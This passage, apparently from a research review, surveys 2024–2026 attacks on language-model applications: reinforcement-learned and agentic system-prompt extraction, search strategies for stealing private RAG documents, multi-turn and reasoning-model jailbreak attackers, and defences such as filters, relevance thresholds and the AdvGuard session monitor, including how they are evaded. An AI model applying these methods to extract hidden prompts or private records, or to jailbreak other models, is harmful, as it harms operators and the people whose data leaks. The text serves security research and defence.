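LeakAgent, by Nie and colleagues, trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning and needs only the target's text output. The attacker model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, writes a query. LeakAgent sends the query to applications with known system prompts and rewards the attacker model according to how closely the replies match those prompts.

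Rewarding only exact matches would give the attacker model too little to learn from, so Nie and colleagues based the reward on *edit distance*, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Plain edit distance penalises a reply that contains the whole secret after a long introduction. The program therefore slides a window as long as the secret along the reply and uses the best match. It converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which makes up 90% of the reward, and the other 10% favours replies of about the right length.

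Earlier reinforcement learning attacks tended to settle on one successful question and repeat it. LeakAgent counters this by sampling the first few tokens of each query at a high temperature and by adding 0.2 to the reward of a query that differs from those that have already done well. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, removing this bonus lowered the average similarity between the extracted text and the hidden prompt by 10%.

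The team trained on 88 system prompts and tested on 58 others. The table shows the average similarity on the team's own edit-based measure. PromptFuzz makes random changes to hand-written requests. In the "GPT-4o refines" column, GPT-4o revises its queries after reading the replies.

| Target | LeakAgent | PromptFuzz | GPT-4o refines | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.718 | 0.252 | 0.615 | 0.569 |
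| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0.744 | 0.706 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.806 | 0.660 | 0.568 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4o | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.599 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.640 | 0.392 | 0.498 | 0.311 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.512 | 0.489 |

LeakAgent scored highest on five of the six targets, though its lead on Claude 3 Haiku was very small. The scores somewhat overstate how well every method would work in a real attack, because the team sent each query ten times and kept the reply closest to the true prompt. An attacker who does not know the prompt cannot tell which reply is closest. Training was unstable, and some runs failed because of the random seed.

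PLeak did very badly in the same study, scoring 0.084 on Llama 3.1 8B. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the targets, which were newer than those in Hui and colleagues' tests and in one case much larger. Size cannot be the main reason, because PLeak also failed on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are about as large as the models it had worked on earlier. The newer models' training is the likelier cause. Hand-written requests still worked well on these models, so training had not simply stopped them from revealing system prompts. It may have made them less responsive to odd strings of tokens, but the study did not test this.

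### Telling a recovered prompt from an invented one

An attacker who doesn't have the original system prompt can compare several replies to help tell real instructions from invented ones. PLeak sends the application four different queries, looks for sentences that any two replies share, and keeps the longest shared text. A model that invents instructions is unlikely to invent the same sentences twice. With this step, the exact-match rate on Poe was 26 points higher than with one query.

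Hui and colleagues also describe a behavioural check, which they take from a 2024 attack called PRSA. The attacker gives the recovered prompt to another application and compares its answers with the target's. Similar answers show that the recovered prompt does the same job, which may be all a competitor wants, but its wording may still be wrong.

Nie and colleagues tested LeakAgent on 12 applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. People familiar with such applications judged whether each recovered text was related to its application. They said yes for all 12 of LeakAgent's texts and two of PLeak's. This test is weak, since a model set up as a travel planner could easily generate a plausible but fake prompt.

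Because instructions shape a model's ordinary answers, an attacker can also try to infer the instructions from those answers. Output2prompt, which Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2024, uses a trained model to infer the system prompt from the target's replies. The attacker never asks for the prompt, so refusing to reveal it offers no protection. But the method cannot infer an instruction that had no effect on the sampled replies. If the library's assistant has a special greeting for the first of January, replies collected in June will not reveal it. In Li and colleagues' tests on 150 system prompts, output2prompt's reconstructions had an average semantic similarity of 41% to the originals and contained 0.3% of their key terms.

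### Agreement as a stand-in for the secret

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, made agreement between replies the score that guides the search. Their attacker is a coding agent with 28 hand-designed tactics, 14 of which take a single message and 14 a conversation. The tactics never change, and what the agent learns for each target is which one to try next. It picks the tactic with the highest value of

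success rate so far + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of attempts so far and n is how many of them used this tactic. The second term favours tactics that the agent has hardly tried. After 11 attempts, a tactic that worked in five out of ten scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, while one that failed on its only attempt scores 2.19. The agent would give the second one another chance.

The agent measures the semantic similarity of replies to the same tactic, then of replies to different tactics, and averages the two scores. An average of at least 0.7 counts as a successful extraction. By this standard, the agent succeeded on all 41 models tested and needed only one message for 33 of them.

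The 100% success rate depends heavily on the threshold, falling to 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85. Zheng and colleagues also sorted the recovered texts by quality. 2% were verbatim, 29% contained specific rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

A model may also give such a description consistently because it learned the description in training, not because it has a system prompt containing it. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of these never named the right one, whichever tactic the agent used. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to text from other companies' models in the training data. All 11 still counted as successful extractions, so consistent replies can be wrong.

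The evidence is better where the original prompt is available. The text recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the system prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. In controlled tests, agreement had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. Agreement therefore seems to be a fair guide to accuracy when a model has a hidden prompt and reveals parts of it, but the figure for the 41 models is weak evidence of how many real prompts the agent found.

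Choosing tactics adaptively helps only if the agent has enough attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, plain requests scored 0.801 after three attempts and the full method scored 0.756. After ten attempts, the full method scored 0.889, tactics chosen at random scored 0.867, and plain requests still scored 0.801. With three attempts, Raccoon, a 2024 collection of hand-written requests, scored far higher than the full method on DeepSeek V3 (0.950 to 0.752) and slightly lower on GPT-4o (0.701 to 0.727).

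### Longer prompts and hidden outputs

Many system prompts are now thousands of tokens long and describe tools, procedures and output formats. An agent may also show its user only a final action. Li and colleagues found that a simple extraction attack did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and worse still when the researchers hid everything except the final answer.

ExtraHerO recovers a hidden system prompt one section at a time, starting from a template of the sections that such prompts usually have. A language model compares each reply with the current draft and describes what is still missing, and a second model writes the next query from that description. A third model tracks how many new words each round adds. Once the description stops changing, the search of that section ends if few new words are appearing. If many still are, the program treats the target's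 replies as made up and starts again with a different approach.

Li and colleagues argue that word-overlap scores mislead because common phrases inflate them. They prefer semantic similarity and a new measure, *structural keyword matching*, which is the share of the original's key terms that appear in the recovered text. The choice of measure decides which method wins on their 150 prompts for GPT-4o:

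| Measure | ExtraHerO | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 16.5% | 19.8% |
| Semantic similarity | 75.1% | 62.6% |
| Structural keywords | 30.9% | 20.0% |

Li and colleagues rightly criticise word overlap, but one of their own examples shows similar faults in the measures they use instead, keyword matching and semantic similarity. The original prompt was for a bot that manages warehouse stock. ExtraHerO's version scored 100% on keyword matching because it contained every key term. It also told the bot to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, which the original never mentions, but keyword matching does not penalise additions. An older attack got only an empty stock report in the bot's usual format and a request for a product code, yet this output scored 83% on semantic similarity, close to ExtraHerO's 85%.

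### Whether the secret is worth keeping

Developers usually hide a system prompt to protect the work that went into it. Hui and colleagues and Li and colleagues both treat prompts as intellectual property that a competitor could copy. Security is another argument for hiding prompts, since a prompt may state when a model should refuse and what exceptions apply. Zheng and colleagues regard extraction as reconnaissance for a larger attack.

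Zhang and Ippolito take the opposing view in their 2023 paper, *Prompts Should Not Be Seen as Secrets*. Zheng and colleagues go further and conclude that secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". Some developers have stopped keeping their prompts secret. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt and Anthropic publishes Claude's, so anyone who extracts those gains little.

Both sides could agree that a password does not belong in a system prompt, but they differ over whether attackers gain much from the rest of it. Li and colleagues tried to measure this gain with a metric called *adversarial utility*, which is the success rate of a later attack that uses the recovered prompt, minus the success rate without it. They used prompt injection as the later attack. On chatbots, even the least useful extraction method raised the injection's success rate by 6.67 points, and ExtraHerO raised it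 most. ExtraHerO's average advantage over earlier methods was 6.0% on chatbots and 30.5% on agents that operate a phone, browser or computer.

These figures support the security argument, but the chatbot test used different wording for the injected instruction in its two conditions, so part of the gain may come from the wording and not from the recovered prompt. Using the same wording with an invented prompt would have separated the two effects.

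### Instructions, filters and session monitors

The cheapest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its instructions. Das and colleagues tested this, a "sandwich" of such warnings before and after the system prompt, and a filter that blocks replies containing long pieces of the prompt. Each figure below is the highest success rate that any of their three hand-written queries reached on any of three sets of prompts:

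| Target | No defence | One instruction | Sandwich | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 17% | 5% | 32% |
| Falcon 3 | 95% | 79% | 6% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 | 89% | 75% | 68% | 21% |

On the two OpenAI models, a single instruction stopped the attack completely. But Zheng and colleagues found almost no benefit from a simple instruction on four newer models. It lowered the average similarity of the recovered text only from 0.719 to 0.676, and on Claude Opus 4.5 the similarity rose slightly. A long warning that described the known kinds of attack lowered the average to 0.587.

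The two results conflict less than they appear to. Das and colleagues used fixed queries and counted a success only when the similarity was at least 0.9. None of the four models Zheng and colleagues tested averaged that much, even without a defence. An instruction may well stop a model from reciting its prompt but not from describing the contents, and only Zheng and colleagues' measure would detect the description. Their scores would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a guess made without access to the target, since any two prompts for AI assistants are bound to be somewhat similar.

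Output filters also reduce verbatim leaks but do not eliminate them. When Hui and colleagues added a filter that deleted any sentence of the system prompt from the reply, PLeak's exact matches on Poe fell from 68% to 30%, and those of the older attacks fell to zero. PromptGuard, Meta's filter for incoming queries, stopped every black-box attack that Nie and colleagues tried on the GPT Store applications except LeakAgent.

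A developer who controls the model can train it to refuse requests for its system prompt. Nie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on LeakAgent's queries, with a refusal as the correct answer to each. When they ran LeakAgent again on the retrained model, LeakAgent's similarity score fell from 0.718 to 0.063. The model's accuracy on a sentiment test did not change, but its score for answering questions about a text fell from 0.513 to 0.459. LeakAgent scored 0.085 against SecAlign, an existing defence against prompt injection, but SecAlign cut accuracy on the sentiment test from 86% to 54%.

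Another approach, ProxyPrompt, makes leaked text less valuable by replacing the system prompt with a substitute that has the same effect on the model but conceals the original wording.

None of these defences uses the history of the conversation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a monitor that does. AdvGuard first checks each query on its own. If the query passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier query in the session, provided the two are similar enough. These links form a graph. A search that keeps rewording the same request produces clusters of strong links, and a small neural network learns to distinguish these from the clusters produced by a user doing something else, such as revising an essay.

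In sessions that mixed attacks with ordinary use, AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. When Nayan and colleagues placed it between the target and versions of PLeak and LeakAgent that adapt to the target's replies, exact matches fell to 1% or less and substring matches to 9% or less. AdvGuard adds about 33 milliseconds per query.

AdvGuard's graph is least useful against attacks that need few messages. The original PLeak searches offline and sends an application four queries, and a single message was enough for most of the models in *Just Ask*. In those cases, detection depends almost entirely on the check of individual queries. False alarms may also limit AdvGuard's use. If one query in a thousand were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would mean blocking about 34 harmless queries for every attack caught.

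## Search for private retrieved documents, 2024 to 2026

The model's input includes the whole system prompt with every message, but a RAG system adds only a few documents from its knowledge base each time. A private document therefore leaks only if the retriever fetches it and the model then discloses it.

### Fetching and disclosing

The operator of a typical RAG system splits the documents into passages, also called *chunks*, and uses an embedding model to turn each one into a vector. The software turns each incoming query into a vector too, and gives the language model the k passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Most attack queries combine text on a topic, which determines what the retriever fetches, with an instruction to repeat what the language model received.

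Either part can fail while the other works, so Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, score them separately. Their retrieval score is the number of different passages fetched, divided by all the passages fetched, repeats included. Their disclosure score measures how closely the wording of the replies matches the fetched passages. Three attacks on a collection of Vietnamese medical questions and answers had these scores out of 100:

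| Attack | Retrieval | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| DGEA | 39.5 | 99.0 |
| IKEA | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The first attack uses random tokens as its topic text. The model copied out everything it received, but the retriever kept fetching the same passages. DGEA, from 2024, chooses each query so that its embedding is far from those of the passages already retrieved. IKEA, from 2025, asks ordinary questions and never asks the model to copy the passages. It retrieved three times as many new passages as random tokens did, but the model paraphrased them in its answers.

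Whether an answer like that counts as a leak depends on the document, because a summary of a patient's record still reveals the diagnosis, while a summary of a novel does not replace the novel.

### Coverage and the random-draw baseline

A jailbreak search can stop at its first success, but an attacker who wants a whole knowledge base has to keep going after extracting the first passage. Success is therefore measured by coverage, the share of passages extracted. Researchers can calculate coverage because they build the collections they attack, whereas an attacker can't because they don't know how many passages there are.

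A useful baseline is a retriever that picks passages at random. If the collection has N passages and each query fetches k of them, the expected coverage after Q queries is

coverage = 1 − (1 − k/N)^Q

If each query retrieves five of 1,000 passages at random, it has a 99.5% chance of missing any given passage. After 200 queries, expected coverage is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Those queries retrieve 1,000 passages in total, but more than a third are repeats. Expected coverage reaches 95% after 598 queries.

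In real retrieval systems, the same query fetches the same passages every time. Repeating an unchanged request therefore retrieves nothing new, although repetition works surprisingly well against a model that samples its replies. Qi and colleagues found that even different queries tend to fetch the same few passages when they are unlike natural language.

Suppose half of the 1,000 passages are easy to reach and receive 90% of the draws. Coverage after 200 queries is then 51% instead of 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 2,300 queries instead of 598. The search slows down after a good start because most later queries return passages the attacker already has.

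An attacker who reads the replies can recognise repeated passages and move to other topics. A good enough search could in principle beat random draws, because one that never repeated a passage would finish in 200 queries.

### From fixed queries to relevance scores

Two attacks from 2024 used no feedback. Zeng and colleagues used pieces of web text as queries in an attack later called TGTB. Zhenting Qi and colleagues used questions from WikiQA, a public dataset, in an attack called PIDE. Both attacks added an instruction to disclose the retrieved text.

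RAG-Thief, published in November 2024, picks a chunk of text it has just extracted, has a language model write what might come before and after it, and sends the result as the next query. This works well for a long document cut into consecutive pieces, but less well if the guesses no longer resemble anything in the collection.

A month later, *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that keeps a list of topics, called *anchors*, each with a relevance score. In every round, the program samples three anchors, favouring those with high scores, and a small language model writes a text about them. The program sends this text in a query and counts a recovered chunk as a repeat if its cosine similarity to one it already has is 0.95 or more.

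New chunks supply new anchors, which start with the highest score then on the list. Anchors that appear in repeated chunks lose relevance:

new score = max(0, old score − penalty)

The penalty is larger for anchors that closely resemble the repeated chunk. The search ends when every score reaches zero, so the attacker can decide when to stop without knowing the size of the collection.

Di Maio and colleagues tested this method, here called Pirate, on three simulated chatbots with 1,000 chunks each. The first held conversations between patients and doctors, the second Wikipedia text, and the third biomedical text. The first two fetched five chunks per query and the third fetched three. Each method made 300 attacks, and most methods could retry an attack with a different instruction if no text came back. A chunk counted as leaked if its ROUGE-L score against the recovered text was at least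 0.5. The table gives the share of chunks retrieved, then the share leaked.

| Method | Medical | Wikipedia | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 37.8% / 37.8% | 8.7% / 8.5% | 21.4% / 17.0% |
| PIDE | 27.5% / 27.5% | 22.1% / 20.6% | 17.4% / 12.3% |
| RAG-Thief | 42.5% / 42.1% | 3.0% / 2.4% | 3.3% / 2.9% |
| Pirate | 56.3% / 56.2% | 34.5% / 20.1% | 32.9% / 27.4% |
| Random draws (calculated) | 78% / – | 78% / – | 59% / – |

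Pirate retrieved the most from every chatbot, but on Wikipedia text it leaked slightly less than PIDE's fixed questions, because the model disclosed a smaller share of what Pirate retrieved. RAG-Thief did worse than fixed queries on two of the three collections. The test probably put it at a disadvantage, because Di Maio and colleagues had tried to avoid sampling several chunks from the same area of knowledge, so the text before or after a chunk was often missing from the collection.

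When run until its scores reached zero, Pirate extracted 95.8%, 78.8% and 88.8% of the three collections in 4,305, 9,805 and 8,155 attacks. Random draws would have matched its retrieval in about 640, 460 and 950 queries, so even the best search in this study mostly retrieved chunks it already had. Pirate still did much better than RAG-Thief. After 1,465 attacks on the medical chatbot, when RAG-Thief had run out of text to extend, Pirate had extracted 87.5% of the chunks and RAG-Thief 68.6%.

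### ALDEN's estimate of the topics

Pirate's scores record which topics have stopped producing new text, but not how much of the collection each topic takes up. If a medical collection has 400 passages on heart disease and ten on snakebite, an attacker should send more queries about heart disease. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, May 2026) estimates these proportions during the attack.

ALDEN extracts keywords from each reply and groups similar ones into clusters. The keyword nearest the centre of a cluster becomes an anchor, and its weight is the cluster's share of all the keywords. For the next query, the program takes the anchor with the greatest weight and adds others that are as far as possible from those already chosen. This second step comes from *active learning*, a family of methods for choosing the most informative examples to label. A language model then writes a candidate query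 for each anchor, and the program scores it as

score = total weight of its topics × (1 − greatest topic overlap with any earlier query)

Another rule is meant to lower the weight of topics the search has visited too often. As published, the rule multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it can't change their order. The normalisation that follows brings the weights closer together, which helps rarer topics somewhat, but the overlap term guards against repetition more directly.

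With 250 queries and three passages per query, ALDEN extracted 688 unique chunks from a medical collection when the target used GPT-4, while Pirate extracted 475. In a separate test aimed at personal information, with Llama 2 as the target model, ALDEN found 574 unique chunks and Pirate found 445. ALDEN found 450 with only its active-learning step and 461 with only its topic estimate, so either part alone was about as good as Pirate. Giving ALDEN the true topic distribution instead of its own estimate improved the results only slightly.

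These counts don't measure how much of the collection leaked. The attack on GPT-4 produced 1,714 leaked chunks including duplicates, but 250 queries can fetch at most 750 passages, so a "chunk" here can't be a whole passage counted once per retrieval. The share leaked also depends on the size of the collection. Lyu and colleagues drew on a dataset of 200,000 medical dialogues. If the knowledge base held all of them, 750 passages would be less than 0.4% of it, and even random draws would produce only one or two repeats.

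In the targeted test on GPT-4, 91.9% of ALDEN's queries leaked at least one item of personal information, such as a phone number or email address, compared with 13.0% of Pirate's. This is the more worrying result for a hospital, because an attacker who wants such details can do serious harm even with very low coverage.

### RAGCrawler's map

In January 2026, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, had taken coverage itself as the objective. If F is the set of documents fetched so far, the value of a new query q is

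gain(q) = expected number of documents that q fetches and F does not contain

This gain can only shrink as F grows. The *greedy* strategy always sends the query with the largest gain. For problems with shrinking gains, a known theorem guarantees that this strategy achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible strategy's coverage with the same number of queries. The theorem assumes that the system handles every query independently.

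An attacker can't follow the greedy strategy exactly, because the fetched documents are hidden and the number of possible queries is practically unlimited. RAGCrawler, the team's program, instead uses the growth of a *knowledge graph*, a network of things linked by relations, as a stand-in for new coverage, so the guarantee does not extend to it. After each reply, a language model extracts facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, such as a novel and its setting. The program adds these facts to the graph and merges duplicates.

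RAGCrawler chooses the next subject by combining two scores. The first is the average growth that followed earlier questions about the subject, plus a bonus for subjects it has rarely tried, much like the rule the agent in *Just Ask* uses to choose tactics. The second is higher for subjects with few links, especially those that lack a kind of link their peers have. Suppose the library's assistant draws on notes about its novels, and the graph records a setting for every novel but one. The program would ask where that novel takes place. If a question is too similar to an earlier one, the program discards it and picks another subject.

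Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each of four public collections, which covered COVID-19, computer science, nutrition and general medicine, and patients' questions to doctors. They tested four target models, with ten documents per query and a limit of 1,000 queries. RAGCrawler's coverage ranged from 46.5% to 84.4% and averaged 66.8%, compared with averages of 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief.

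If each query retrieved ten documents at random, coverage would reach 66.8% after 110 queries and exceed 99.9% after 1,000. The next table shows how many queries RAGCrawler needed when the target used Llama 3.1 8B and the limit was 5,000 queries.

| Collection | 50% coverage | 70% coverage | 90% coverage | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers | 1,107 | 4,040 | Not reached | 72.5% |
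| Computer science papers | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 | 93.6% |
| Nutrition and medicine | 200 | 595 | 1,753 | 97.7% |
| Patients' questions | 209 | 568 | 2,434 | 94.1% |
| Random draws (calculated) | 69 | 120 | 230 | Over 99.9% |

On the patients' questions, IKEA reached 50% almost as quickly, in 212 queries, but needed 1,231 to reach 70%. So RAGCrawler's map helped most after the easily reached documents had run out.

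In this study, a document counted as covered if the model received it and did not refuse to answer, even if the answer didn't use that document. To test how useful the recovered material was, Yao and colleagues built a second RAG system from the replies RAGCrawler collected and asked both systems the same questions. The copy answered between 38% and 53% of them. A copy built from the replies IKEA collected about the computer science papers answered under 2%, although IKEA had covered 51% of that collection.

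RAG-Thief's low average partly reflects four scores of zero against GPT-4o-mini, which refused its requests. In 2024, Di Maio and colleagues ran RAG-Thief on the same model and leaked 41.9% of their medical collection, which also consisted of patients' questions to doctors. The wording of the instruction or updates to the model might explain the difference. Results also depend on the retriever. Changing only its embedding model raised RAGCrawler's coverage of the COVID-19 papers from 49.4% to 76.5%, a larger gap than that between the averages of RAGCrawler and IKEA.

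### Six attacks on equal terms

In February 2026, Qi and colleagues released a benchmark that runs six attacks under the same conditions. Its main collections are medical conversations, emails from the energy company Enron, text about Harry Potter and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. CopyBreak comes from a later version of the RAG-Thief paper. A language model generates the "random sentences". For "random targets", the attack samples points in the embedding space from Wikipedia text and then builds queries to match them.

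The table gives the average retrieval score, again the share of fetched passages that were new. In the second column, the retriever uses a relevance threshold to ignore passages that are not similar enough to the query. In the third, there is no defence, but each attack has to avoid queries similar to its own earlier ones.

| Attack | No defence | Relevance threshold | More varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|
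| Random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 | 25.1 |
| Random targets | 56.9 | 28.7 | 71.8 |
| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 | 67.2 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 | 35.5 |

An attack that chose targets at random and learned nothing from replies scored within four points of DGEA, and scored higher once both had to vary their queries. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback may therefore come from spreading queries widely. DGEA also depends on knowing the target's embedding model, and its score fell sharply when the attacker used a different one. CopyBreak and IKEA, which write queries in natural language, did about equally well whether or not the embedding models matched.

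IKEA's score rose when Qi and colleagues added the threshold, but the defence didn't necessarily help the attacker. A threshold reduces how many passages are fetched, so the share that is new can rise even if the number of new passages falls. The benchmark would be easier to interpret if it also gave each attack's coverage of the collection.

How an operator stored documents also affected how much attacks extracted. Attacks extracted the least from fixed-length chunks with overlapping ends, partly because the overlaps repeat the same text. They extracted the most per token from documents reduced to short statements of fact, which contain private details more densely.

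Pirate, ALDEN and RAGCrawler are not among the six attacks, and ALDEN's comparison does not include RAGCrawler. The evidence that each of these methods beats its rivals comes from the team that designed it.

### What operators can do

**Access control before retrieval** excludes documents the user has no right to read from the search. If a patient's query can search only that patient's records, no wording will retrieve anyone else's, so the model never receives them and can't disclose them. The operator has to keep permissions up to date for every document and for every chunk, summary or index made from it. Ordinary users lose answers that depend on other people's records, such as how similar cases turned out.

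Access control doesn't fit every product. A company that sells access to a technical library wants each subscriber to be able to ask about any page, but doesn't want one subscriber to copy the whole library. Permissions can't allow the questions and prevent the copying, because each query is legitimate on its own. The four defences in Qi and colleagues' benchmark also don't include access control, so the case for it rests on how it works rather than on a measured comparison.

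**Relevance thresholds** are easy to add. In the benchmark, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 brought nearly every attack's retrieval score close to zero. But recall of the passages ordinary users needed fell steeply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. People who describe a problem vaguely or use the wrong term would probably lose answers first. A threshold of 0.3 weakened DGEA and the random attacks but had less effect on CopyBreak and IKEA, whose queries typically scored around 0.4.

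**Query limits** cap how many documents a user can retrieve in a day. With 50 queries a day and ten documents per query, the cap is 500. At 50 queries a day, RAGCrawler would need four days to cover half of the 1,000 nutrition documents and 81 days to cover 70% of the COVID-19 papers. An attacker with several accounts would need less time, and a researcher or support worker with a legitimate need may reach the limit partway through the day.

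Fetching fewer documents per query has a similar effect. On the COVID-19 papers, RAGCrawler's coverage after 1,000 queries was about 28% with five documents per query and more than 60% with 20. But the model then has fewer sources for each answer when fewer documents are fetched, which matters most for questions that draw on several documents.

**Checks on queries and replies** are less reliable. A language model that screened incoming queries stopped most attacks in the benchmark but not IKEA, and a similar detector flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries. Yao and colleagues argue that the attack is visible only across a whole series of queries and suggest monitoring the series, but they did not test this. AdvGuard, the session monitor for system prompts, checks for rewordings of one request, whereas a monitor for document theft would have to check for unusually broad exploration and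 might also flag a curious new employee.

To limit disclosure, Qi and colleagues had the model summarise relevant material instead of quoting it. On the Vietnamese collection, this cut the disclosure score from 99.0 to 12.9 for DGEA and from 100.0 to 4.2 for random tokens. Lyu and colleagues, however, found that summarising documents before the model answered did little to reduce the number of chunks leaked to ALDEN. A summary can also reveal a sensitive fact in different words. Ordinary users lose access to the exact text, which they may need to check a dosage or a contract clause.

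### Test collections and real ones

All four studies simulate private knowledge bases with public or synthetic text. This avoids exposing real people, but the target models may have learned some of this text in training. If a model outputs a well-known passage about Harry Potter, the passage didn't necessarily come from the retrieved documents.

The samples are also tidier than a company's files. Yao and colleagues removed duplicates, and Di Maio and colleagues chose chunks that were spread across topics. A real archive may contain 12 drafts of the same contract, which would fill the top results and make new documents harder to reach. But an attacker who recovers one draft may not need the other 11, so document coverage could understate the loss.

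Collection size probably makes the greatest difference. Yao and colleagues point out that RAGCrawler's language-model cost per query doesn't grow with the collection, but the number of queries does. The full set of COVID-19 papers has about 171,300 documents. At ten documents per query, fetching them all would take at least 17,130 queries, even if no document came up twice. RAGCrawler needed 4,040 queries to reach 70% of a sample of 1,000 documents. Their largest test used 2,000 documents.

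Price alone would not stop a determined attacker. Yao and colleagues cite a commercial search service that charges $20 per 1,000 requests. At that rate, those 17,130 queries would cost about $343. Sending them from one account at 50 a day would take more than 11 months.

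## Attackers that converse, learn and redesign their own search, 2024 to 2026

In PAIR and TAP, the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, the attacker model's weights never change, and people wrote the search procedure. Newer methods send the target several prompts in one conversation, train the attacker model, or have an agent rewrite the search procedure. Papers on these methods report higher success rates, but many of the methods also use more queries or a more capable attacker model, either of which can raise the success rate without a better search.

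### Search over conversations

When the target keeps the conversation, its reply on turn t depends on everything before it:

R_t ~ q_T(· | P₁, R₁, …, P_{t−1}, R_{t−1}, P_t)

The attacker now searches for an effective sequence of messages, so no single message has to contain the whole request. A user of the library's reading assistant could ask about the suspects one at a time without ever asking who committed the murder. An early refusal can make the attack harder, because it stays in the target's input.

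*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the search among four roles. A *planner* writes plans for whole conversations in sets of ten, and receives the earlier sets so that it can make new plans different. The attacker model writes each message, and a *verifier* scores each reply from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as success. If the score stays level or rises, the attacker model moves to the next step of the plan. If the score falls, a *prompt optimizer* rewrites the message, up to four times. When a plan ends early, the planner extends it, up to seven turns in total.

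The team compared X-Teaming with PAIR and with ActorAttack, a multi-turn method from 2024, on HarmBench requests:

| Target | PAIR | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 42.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.7% | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 68.6% | 98.1% |

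X-Teaming's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a larger search, with 50 plans of up to ten turns instead of the usual ten plans of seven turns. That allows 500 messages rather than 70, not counting rewrites. The larger search also succeeded on 96.2% of requests to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against multi-turn attacks, the attack success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40, and using 50 plans did not raise it further. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 requests, in which case the gain would be 11 requests. Rahman and colleagues credit the variety of the plans, but going from ten plans to 40 also quadruples the number of conversations. Running the same ten plans four times each would have shown how much the variety contributed.

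X-Teaming did far worse when another team ran it. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 21.5% on Llama-3-8B, compared with the original 85.5%. Their attacker model had seven billion parameters, while Rahman and colleagues had used a 32-billion-parameter attacker, with GPT-4o as the planner. Hu and colleagues also scored only the final prompt of each attack, using HarmBench's classifier and a check for refusal phrases. Rahman and colleagues had scored attacks with GPT-4o, which had also guided the search. GPT-4o agreed with HarmBench's classifier on 84.5% of cases, so the change of classifier probably explains only a small part of the gap.

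### Four reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues used a much simpler design. Their attackers were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the targets could not see this reasoning. Each attacker received its goal and general instructions in a single system prompt. The researchers tested 70 requests with each of 36 attacker-target pairs, producing 2,520 ten-turn conversations that each opened with a greeting.

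The overall success rate of 97.14% combines every pairing of attacker and target. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers' combined rate was only 2.86%. Across the seven categories of request, between 2.31% and 7.89% of individual replies received the maximum harm score.

The attackers' success rates also differed greatly. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

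As a control, the team sent the 70 requests directly to each target. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most maximum-harm replies, to three of the 70 requests (4.28%). Each target apparently replied once to each direct request, but gave the four attackers combined up to 40 replies per request. The control therefore can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of extra tries.

The journal version, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, adds a second control. Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and had it attack the nine targets on ten of the requests. Only four of 900 replies received the maximum harm score, and the team concluded that advanced reasoning is essential. But they had tested and refined the instructions for reasoning models, which may have put DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage. The replies it drew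 still averaged 0.885 on the harm scale, above the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, so reasoning probably helps an attacker but clearly isn't enough.

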